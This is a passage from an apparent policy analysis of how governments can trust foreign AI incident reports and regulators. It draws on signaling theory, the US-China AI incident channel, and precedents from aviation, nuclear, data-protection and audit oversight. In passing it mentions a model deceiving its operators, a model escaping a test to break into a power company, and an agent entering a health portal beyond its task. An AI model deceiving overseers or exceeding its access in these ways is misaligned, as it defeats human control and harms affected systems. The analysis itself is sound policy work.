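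After the Gulf War, Iraq had to prove to UN inspectors that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It destroyed most of its stocks in 1991 but obstructed the inspectors for much of the decade. Saddam Hussein had some reason to fear the inspectors, who wanted to visit sites that his guards used. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on those guards. He also wanted Iran to think that he might still have some weapons. Foreign governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The weapons no longer existed when the United States invaded in 2003 to remove them.

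A report on a military AI incident could expose a state in a similar way. To prove that a targeting model always stops when its operators tell it to, B would have to describe how operators give the order, how long the model takes to respond and what has gone wrong in tests. C might find this reassuring, but A's military planners would study the same details for ways to make the model fail.

Silence is therefore weak evidence of a violation. If a fifth of military AI programmes break their own safety rules and all of those stay silent, but 90 percent of the compliant ones do too, silence raises the probability of a violation only from 20 to about 22 percent. Bad news can also mislead, since a report that a military model is alarmingly capable may be a boast meant to deter an enemy, much like Saddam Hussein's hints to Iran that he had weapons of mass destruction.

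### What would make a lie expensive

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a leader to make a message believable. The leader can sink costs by spending money up front on something a bluffer wouldn't think worth it, such as moving troops to a border. Or the leader can tie hands by making a public commitment that voters or colleagues will punish the leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war because neither side can then easily back down.

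The leaders Fearon describes want to show that they will fight, but a state that wants to reassure C has to show that it won't. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later applied similar reasoning to reassurance, arguing that a gesture works if a hostile state would lose too much by making it. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks there.

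A false statement that "no serious safety incident occurred" is as easy to write as a true one, but a long run of detailed reports is harder to fake. For example, a law might require a defence ministry to list, every three months, each exercise in which operators had to override a model, with the date, the contractor and the repair. To invent such lists for ten years, officials would have to keep them consistent with budget requests, contractors' accounts and the memories of several hundred soldiers. Leaving an exercise out is much easier, so the detail protects a state relying on the reports better against invented entries than against missing ones.

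### People who can contradict the government

A government is constrained only if somebody can punish it for lying. Kenneth Schultz studied one possible punisher, the opposition party, in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). In his model, a government threatens a foreign state while the opposition, which also knows whether the government wants to fight, tries to win the next election. The opposition can gain by criticising a bluff, so the government bluffs less. If the opposition supports the threat, the foreign state has a second reason to believe it, because the opposition might have gained by disagreeing.

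For C, the equivalent would be a statement on military AI endorsed by opposition members of the defence committee. They would need to know the facts and be free to object. Members of the US Congress's intelligence committees learn about many secret programmes, but secrecy rules limit what they can say. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and Wyden, who knew about the agency's bulk collection of phone records, could not reveal it in public. Wyden belonged to the president's party, but an opposition senator would have faced the same rules.

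The truth came out in June 2013 because Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave secret documents to journalists. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, which makes no exception for leaks in the public interest. Until then, courts had been of little use. In February 2013, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to monitor them. In 2015, after Snowden's documents became public, a federal appeals court ruled that the government's collection of phone records was illegal.

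American courts protect newspapers much better than they protect newspapers' sources. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge who would never order the Pentagon to publish an AI incident report might therefore let a newspaper publish a leaked one. This gives C a real chance of learning about a grave incident, but only if an engineer is willing to risk prison by leaking the report.

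Rival authorities inside the government are less risky for the engineer. Inspectors general investigate their own departments and report to both the department's head and Congress. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An investigator who has seen this may still write an honest report on a military model, but is less likely to fight for the report's publication.

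### Can a party-state tie its own hands?

Schultz's argument seems to leave party-states with no way to be believed. Jessica Weeks disagrees in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argues that an autocrat also has an audience if powerful colleagues can remove him, would want to punish him for backing down, and are visible enough for foreigners to take this into account. She compared how often states resisted threats made by different kinds of government after the Second World War. Threats from single-party states worked about as well as those from democracies, but threats from personal dictators, who control the security services and everybody's careers, worked less well.

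China is a single-party state, but it has moved toward personal rule since Weeks wrote. Xi had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018, and by early 2026 he had removed most of the generals on the Central Military Commission. Outsiders can't easily name anyone left who could punish him.

Senior officials would also have to be willing to punish a leader for hiding information from other states. They might turn on a leader who looked weak toward the United States, but it is hard to imagine them doing so because he hid a military AI accident from foreigners. Weeks therefore gives C a reason to take a Chinese threat seriously, but much less reason to rely on a Chinese safety report. Xi's repeated statements that AI must stay under human control probably bind his subordinates, since a general who ignored them would be defying the leader, but they bind Xi himself much less.

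### American disclosures as Beijing reads them

Officials in Beijing have the same problem when they assess American military AI, though they have far more to read. For instance, they learned from the lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department that the department objected to a contract ruling out fully autonomous weapons. Washington could not learn anything comparable from a Chinese court. But this disclosure was alarming rather than reassuring.

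Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argue in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999) that openness can make a crisis worse. An open society produces so many statements that a rival cannot tell which ones reflect policy. Journalists give more space to belligerent voices, and foreign officials tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. In November 2026, for example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, praised a new understanding with Beijing on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also told the same interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese analyst could base a report to superiors on either remark.

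American party politics helps Beijing less than it helps country C, because the opposition in Schultz's argument provides information only if it gains from disagreeing with the government. An opposition politician in Washington can win votes by exposing a model that harmed patients, but would win few by showing that the president's military AI is too dangerous to China, and politicians in both parties attack their opponents for being soft on Beijing.

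Beijing may also refuse to distinguish the companies from the government. If it concluded from the June 2026 export-control order that Washington controls American AI developers, it would treat an incident report from OpenAI as a statement by the American state, and the low release rate in the last row of the table would apply.

An older case suggests how long such disbelief can last. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. He changed his mind only when he toured the American sites in December 1991. This is one man's account, written after he moved to the United States. If it is accurate, officials running the Soviet programme disbelieved a true statement for 22 years, even though it came from a country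 with a free press, an opposition and independent courts.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security. The CAC and China's industry ministry took part only as supporting agencies.

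*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published by Sandia National Laboratories in April 2025, judged the results modest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration. Before that change, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

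Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The two governments held the first session in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these seventh of the eight.

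*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which use nearly the same words. One difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI", but this is probably only vocabulary. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that American officials had described a system for incidents that threaten national security before the summit.

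In a November speech in New York, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, and quotes his warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

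Cold War agreements were more precise. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Each side therefore knew roughly when the other was required to notify it. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that the United States and China lack such shared criteria and could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

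The channel is likely to work best for that danger. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would have a strong reason to call, because Beijing might otherwise think it was under attack. Washington would have almost no reason to call about a model that deceived its operators inside an American military laboratory. From a year without alerts, Beijing could therefore infer something about accidents that cross borders but hardly anything about other incidents. The other side may also refuse to take a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

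The dialogue began within trade talks, and trade disputes could make either side less willing to use it. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a dangerous model would have to consider that the admission might help justify the next restriction. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though even these could suffer from the two governments' distrust. In separate dealings, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", Xinhua reports.

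Domestic reporting laws could make the channel more useful even if nothing were published. A government can only pass on what it knows, and neither country's laws reliably require a developer to report an accident with an unreleased model. When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, no American law required the company to tell the US government. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, the US government might have had no information to give when Chinese officials called.

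### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, according to AsiaOne, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

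Nobody can settle which is right by checking the text. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention armies. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons was equally impossible to verify, but the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

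In Fearon's terms, the Shenzhen agreement sinks no costs and ties the leaders' hands very loosely. If a journalist discovered that an American model had launched a strike by itself, Trump could reply that the strike was not a major one. If the model were Chinese, Xi could reply that he had never agreed to Bessent's wording. No law in either country requires its armed forces to tell the other country about a breach. The phrase "a human being involved" could also describe an officer who approves a list of fifty targets in a minute.

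Bessent's statement still has some value, because officers in the Pentagon who oppose an autonomous weapon can now quote a member of the cabinet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and could use the meeting to write the agreement down and define what counts as a major military operation.

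## How governments judge each other's regulators

Few governments could examine every foreign AI developer themselves. They faced the same problem decades ago with foreign airlines, reactors and databases, and often dealt with it through recognition, which means formally deciding to rely on another state's regulator instead of checking for themselves. Nobody yet runs such a system for AI regulators, but the older ones have existed long enough to show where they go wrong.

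| Field | Who judges | What they judge | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | The US aviation regulator | Whether a foreign regulator supervises its airlines to international standards | That country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States |
| Aircraft designs | The regulator of each importing state | How far to rely on the regulator that certified the design | The importing state does more of its own testing |
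| Nuclear power | Other treaty members, and visiting experts whom the state invites | The regulator's powers, staff and separation from promoters of nuclear energy | Recommendations |
| Personal data | The European Commission, subject to EU courts | Whether a country protects data about as well as the EU does | Companies lose the easiest legal way to send data there |

### Rating the regulator, not the airline

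In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then began to ask whether foreign governments were supervising their airlines properly. According to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the FAA visited 12 countries as a trial and made the programme permanent in 1992. Two thirds of the first regulators it assessed had deficiencies.

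Under this programme, FAA inspectors assess a country's aviation regulator, not its individual airlines. They compare the regulator with eight elements of good oversight set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The elements, listed in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, range from basic aviation law and staff training to surveillance and the resolution of safety concerns. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 2 if it has even one serious gap, such as missing laws, too little expertise, untrained staff, poor guidance for inspectors or inadequate records. Otherwise it is in Category 1.

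Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer American surveillance, but may not add or change any. Airlines with no such flights cannot start any unless they hire aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline. Thailand stayed in Category 2 from 2015 to 2025 because its regulator had too few technical officers and had problems certifying the transport of hazardous goods, according to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Thailand had hoped for an upgrade by 2018. Mexico got its rating back after a little over two years, during which the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help. Even Israel, an American ally, was in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012, according to Claims Journal (2012).

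A downgrade hurts every airline in the country, even the well-run ones, which gives them a reason to press their government for a better regulator. The FAA credits the programme with a large improvement, and reported in a 2022 policy statement in the Federal Register that 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1. Some of the improvement may come from a change in which countries are rated, because the FAA now removes those that have no flights to the United States and little contact with American inspectors.

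In the same statement, the FAA acknowledged that a rating becomes unreliable after two years without such contact. It had previously waited four years before removing a country from its list, and it worried that an outdated Category 1 gave travellers "a false sense of safety". It also decided to freeze new services as soon as it warns a country of a reassessment. One stated aim was to resist outside pressure for delay.

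The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), its list of ratings for April that year, puts China in Category 1 and Russia in Category 2. China's rating is possible because none of the eight elements covers whether the ruling party can overrule the regulator or how much the public learns. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, and three years later China had not published a final report. A government can trust China's regulator to supervise pilots and maintenance while learning very little from it about an accident.

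The FAA's checklist may be good enough for airlines, because nobody can hide an airliner crash and American inspectors can examine Chinese aircraft that land in the United States. If country C used the same checklist for AI, it would assess extraction but not release.

### After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Aviation regulators also rely on one another to approve new designs. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the checking, and the others usually accept its certificate after a lighter review. In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

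China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the EU's regulator, EASA, on March 12, while the FAA still insisted it saw no safety problem. Old American allies, including Britain and Australia, broke with convention by ignoring the FAA's view (Fortune, 2019). By March 13, the plane was flying only in the United States (Aviation Today, 2019), and President Trump then grounded it there too. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and may have enjoyed embarrassing Boeing, but it made the right decision two days before the FAA did. A regulator under party control can therefore give the better warning when a foreign company is at fault.

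The FAA had good lawyers, plenty of engineers and independent courts behind it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames its failure over the aircraft partly on "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do some of its certification work, and some of them did not pass on safety concerns. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), adds that FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Boeing also withheld a simulator test in which its pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, although federal guidance assumed a pilot would need four.

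Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and criticised both Boeing and the FAA. Both replied that the certification had followed the rules. If so, a foreign government that had checked only whether the FAA applied its rules would have found nothing wrong.

EASA told the FAA on April 1, 2019 that there would be "no delegation" this time on the 737 Max. BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety* lists EASA's other conditions: a broader design review of its own, a sufficient understanding of both crashes, and training for crews. About 20 European experts then worked on the aircraft for some 20 months. They examined the whole flight control system, not just MCAS, and their study of the wiring led to a further change. According to EASA (2020), the agency required the same technical changes as the FAA. It differed mainly in letting pilots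 silence a distracting false alarm and in temporarily banning the autopilot for some precision landings.

Before the 737 MAX crashes, EASA had been reducing its own checks on aircraft that the FAA approved. In January 2021, its director said that it had stopped reducing them and would review American designs more closely. The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets* reports that the closer review also applied to aircraft from Canada and Brazil, although the FAA had led the original certification of the MAX. One regulator's failure can therefore reduce trust in other regulators.

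EASA could take 20 months because the aircraft was grounded and airlines would fly the design for decades. The AI Office's unit for the most advanced models is small, and developers often replace a model within months. A government that stops trusting a foreign AI regulator may be unable to do that regulator's work itself in time.

### What reviewers missed in Japan

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety explicitly requires independence. Article 8, in the text published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, requires each member to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Each member reports on how well it is meeting its duties, and the others discuss the report at a review meeting. A state can also invite a team of foreign regulators to examine its own regulator. The treaty has no penalties, which makes it easy to join, and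 it had 95 parties in April 2024.

Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It answered to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, as The Japan Times (2011) explained after the Fukushima accident. This arrangement was public, yet Japan kept it through four review meetings between 1999 and 2008.

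An IAEA team visited Tokyo from June 25 to 30, 2007, to review Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA. In its report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the team accepted that NISA was in effect independent of the economy ministry's energy agency and suggested that the law could make this clearer. The team had some reason to be more suspicious. In 2002, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had admitted to falsifying inspection records for years, and it emerged that Japanese officials had given the company information identifying the engineer who reported it. Engineers at other plants would have learned more about whether they could trust the regulator from that episode than from any law.

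On March 11, 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. An IAEA team of nearly 20 experts visited soon afterwards and pointed to an underestimated tsunami risk and the need for an independent regulator (Tanaka, 2011, *IAEA experts point to tsunami risks, regulatory body independence*). A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later described the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, as regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A stronger regulator would probably have pressed TEPCO harder about its sea defences, though the tsunami might still have overwhelmed the plant.

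Foreign reviewers had reasons to be lenient. They came at the host's invitation, they stayed less than a week, and most worked for regulators that would later be reviewed themselves. The IAEA also exists partly to promote nuclear energy, so it had some of the conflict of interest that Article 8 forbids. A group of AI regulators that reviewed one another would have similar problems, at least at first.

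Peer review has been more useful since Japan replaced NISA with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. In 2016, experts from 17 countries spent 12 days reviewing the new authority. They found it independent and transparent, but told it to strengthen its technical competence before reactors restarted. Another team visited early in 2026, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) made the results public about a week after the authority received them. Such reviews can help governments that want better regulators, but they give other governments little incentive to improve theirs.

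### Can the EU still rely on the FTC?

The EU restricts the export of personal data because otherwise a company could avoid European privacy law by moving its files abroad. The easiest legal way to export it is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without further permission.

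The Commission has made this finding about the United States three times, first in 2000. The Court of Justice annulled the first two decisions, in *Schrems I* (2015) and *Schrems II* (2020), after challenges by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist. It found that American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and that Europeans had too few ways to challenge it. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) notes that the Commission made its third decision, in 2023, against the European Parliament's non-binding advice.

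The European Commission's 2023 decision, the basis of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to supervise private companies. An American company that joins publicly promises to follow certain privacy rules, and the FTC can punish it for breaking that promise. As evidence of the FTC's independence, the European Commission cited the statute that let the president remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

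On the day of the ruling, Schrems's organisation, noyb, called for an end to the framework. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 references to the FTC in the 2023 decision. Its letter to the Commission, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), argues that the conflict will outlast President Trump, because the EU's treaties require independent oversight of data protection and the American constitution now forbids it. The letter asks for a repeal with transition periods, so that companies do not lose their legal basis for transfers overnight as they did in 2015 and 2020.

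The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), reminded the Commission that EU law looks at both the "existence and effective functioning" of an independent authority. She asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework, but did not ask it to withdraw the decision.

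Officials from both sides answered the critics at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said FTC commissioners "remain fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that he saw no practical effect. Greenstein added that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and arbitrators have had a chance to resolve it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely agreed, but said the assessment was continuing. More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework by then.

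A separate case may end the framework first. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the 2023 decision, and the EU's General Court dismissed his claims in September 2025. His appeal, pending at the Court of Justice, concerns bulk surveillance and the independence of the Data Protection Review Court, a body inside the US Justice Department that hears Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies. The General Court judged the facts as they stood in 2023, so the appeal may not settle what *Slaughter* means for the FTC. Schrems has been preparing a case on that question but had not filed it by November 19.

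Lawyers disagree about how far the damage extends. noyb believes that the reasoning in *Slaughter* also destroys the review court's independence, but an opinion piece from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes this. According to Verfassungsblog, the ruling still lets a president limit his own power by executive order, so Trump could restore some of the FTC's independence that way. But a later order could remove it, and members of an American surveillance oversight board say he has already dismissed them in violation of such an order.

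### Legal independence or a record of enforcement?

noyb is mainly asking whether the law protects the FTC, while Greenstein is asking whether the FTC still does its job. For an ordinary breach by a company that no politician cares about, Greenstein's question is the better one, because a dismissed commissioner's successor will probably punish it too.

An enforcement record is a poor guide to rare cases, however. Suppose the FTC receives 100 good complaints and the White House wants it to drop two, against companies close to the president. If the FTC obeys, it still enforces the law in 98 percent of cases, and a European official looking at the totals would see almost no change. The problem is worse because, as Greenstein observes, few complaints reach the FTC, so Europeans have fewer cases to judge by.

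Legal protection can also fail in practice before the law changes. Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025, when the statute and a 90-year-old precedent still protected them. Biometric Update reported at the time that legal experts thought the data framework was in danger. A foreign government that watched only the law would have noticed the change 15 months late.

Country C should therefore look for decisions that the regulator's own government disliked, and check what happened to the people who made them. Such cases are rare, but C can learn more from one of them than from many routine fines. If C finds none, the regulator's legal protection is the best remaining evidence of how it would handle a grave incident, provided that the courts in its country enforce that protection.

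### How politics affects these judgements

The European Commission wanted data to keep flowing each time it assessed the United States, because a refusal would have disrupted a large part of European business. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's first two decisions. The first had lasted 15 years, and Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance were a major reason it was struck down.

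The state under assessment can also apply pressure. On January 29, 2026, Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify four models of Gulfstream business jet. Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) reports that he said the United States would decertify Canadian aircraft and threatened a 50 percent tariff on them. Days later, the head of the FAA said he expected other authorities to accept its certifications, according to Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026).

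Canada approved all four models within a month. Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs* notes that the FAA had only conditionally certified two of them, because of concerns about ice. Canada's engineers may have been about to approve the jets anyway, but outsiders can't be sure of that, so a Canadian certificate for an American aircraft is slightly less informative than it was in 2025. The United States could make a similar demand about its tests of AI models in trade talks.

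A government assessing another country's regulator can protect its judgement by giving the decision to officials who do not negotiate trade deals, and by letting private citizens challenge it in court. Max Schrems, who was a law student when he began his campaign, did more to correct the European Commission's assessments of US data protection than any government did.

### Why an index cannot supply the reporting rate

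An official in C who lacks the time to do this might look up a country's score in an international index. The World Justice Project, an American non-profit, scores countries from 0 to 1 on the rule of law, using surveys of the public and of legal experts. In 2024, Denmark scored 0.90, Germany 0.83, the United States 0.70, Hungary 0.50 and China 0.47. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, relies on academic experts to score liberal democracy, also from 0 to 1. Its 2024 scores were 0.88 for Denmark, 0.75 for the United States and 0.04 for China. Both projects lowered the American score after Trump began dismissing regulators in 2025, V-Dem by much more.

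Neither index measures the chance of reporting, so its score can't be used as the reporting rate, r. The two scores would also give very different results. With p at 20 percent, a clean year would lower C's estimate to 11.7 percent using China's World Justice Project score of 0.47, but only to 19.4 percent using its V-Dem score of 0.04. The scores differ because the indexes cover different subjects, not because either is wrong. The World Justice Project averages eight subjects, and China does much better on public order than on limits to government power. V-Dem measures elections and civil liberties as well as courts.

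A national score also hides differences between regulators in the same country. The American score covers both the FAA, which certified the 737 MAX, and the Attorney General who sued OpenAI. It does not reflect the confidentiality rule in California's SB 53, which applies regardless of how honest the state's judges are.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has indicators that are more relevant because they describe individual regulators. They score the governance of agencies in fields such as energy, telecoms and rail from 0, the best, to 6. But officials supply the answers about their own country, and most of the questions concern formal rules, so a government can improve its score by rewriting a statute even if it does not intend to obey it. The indicators also do not cover the bodies that enforce AI laws.

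C can still use the indices to form a first guess. Hanretty and Koop's finding about the rule of law gives C reason to expect more from Germany's regulators than from Hungary's. C should replace that guess as soon as it has evidence about the enforcer itself.

### What an assessment of AI regulators would have to examine

The aviation checklist is a good starting point for judging whether an enforcer can get information from AI developers. A government assessing another state's enforcer would also ask whether it has legal power over unreleased models, whether its staff can access and understand the developer's logs, and who chooses and pays any outside evaluators. China's filing rules would do badly on unreleased models, and California's SB 53 would do badly on access to logs.

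C would have to add questions about release, which nobody asks about in aviation. It would ask whether the law makes publication the default, who can stop it, and how long the enforcer usually takes to publish. It would also ask whether the enforcer may warn a foreign government directly, as the EU's rules already allow under an agreement.

C could use past incidents to see how these rules work. Suppose ten incidents in country A became public through victims, journalists or foreign police. C would ask A's enforcer whether it already knew about each one and had told anyone outside the government. If the enforcer knew of six and had announced three of those, extraction is about 0.6, release is about 0.5, and their product, r, is about 0.3. With p at 20 percent, a clean year would then lower C's estimate to 14.9 percent.

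Ten cases give only a rough estimate of r. With three out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65, which would put C's estimate anywhere from 19 percent down to 8 percent. All ten incidents had outside witnesses, so the enforcer may do worse with incidents inside a laboratory. The method also depends on honest answers, which C can sometimes get, as Euractiv did from the European Commission about the RubyGems case.

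A single grade for a whole country would be too crude, because C might reasonably trust A's enforcer about a private firm but not about A's army. The consequences should also vary in severity. The FAA lets existing flights continue but blocks new ones. Similarly, C could let its hospitals keep using a model they already have but stop them from buying the developer's next one.

A rating would need to expire, probably well before aviation's two years, and C should reopen it early after events such as a new secrecy law, an incident that the enforcer missed, or the dismissal of the enforcer's head. Under this rule, the EU would have reviewed its reliance on the FTC in March 2025, when the commissioners lost their jobs, without waiting for the Supreme Court to rule.

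## Checks that do not depend on the other state's regulator

Assessing a foreign regulator takes time, and country C may conclude only that it shouldn't rely on that regulator. C could then try direct inspection, in which its own officials examine a firm or its records. It could also demand disclosures from any developer that sells in C, test the models it can obtain, or help monitor the data centres where developers train them. The United States has tried direct inspection in China, where it spent nearly 20 years seeking access to the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

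### Why China kept American inspectors out

A company that sells shares to the American public must have an outside auditor check its accounts. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers, which record the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. Congress included foreign auditors because exempting them would have left a "significant loophole", according to a legislative record quoted in the PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*. By 2022, the board was inspecting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China still refused access.

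Hundreds of Chinese businesses entered US markets by merging with American shell companies whose shares were already listed, which let them avoid an initial review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, report that more than 50 China-based firms left the exchanges or had to stop trading in 2011 and 2012 because of fraud and other violations. American investors lost billions of dollars, and American courts could do little because the people responsible and their assets were in China.

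The SEC asked the Chinese affiliates of the four biggest accounting firms for their working papers. The affiliates refused, saying their managers could be imprisoned under China's laws on state secrets and archives. China's securities regulator eventually allowed the papers to be released, and in 2015 the affiliates paid fines of $500,000 each. The SEC could have barred them from auditing American-listed companies, but Chinese state media reportedly boasted that they were "too big to ban".

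Talks about routine inspections also failed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes a 2013 memorandum and a 2016 trial. The trial broke down because the Americans thought they were seeing too little. Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the working papers first, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China Hong Kong Determinations*. An AI inspector who accepted that condition would see only the developer's logs that the Chinese government had chosen to hand over.

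### The delisting threat and the 2022 agreement

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed in December 2020, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three consecutive years, which Congress later cut to two. In December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) formally found that China was blocking its inspections. The finding applied to every PCAOB-registered audit firm based in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of these firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

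China signed an agreement, the Statement of Protocol, on August 26, 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out the board's three conditions for complete access. The first was that its inspectors could choose which audit firms, audits and possible violations to examine without consulting the Chinese authorities. The second was that they could see complete working papers and keep the information they needed. The third was that they could directly question anyone involved in an audit.

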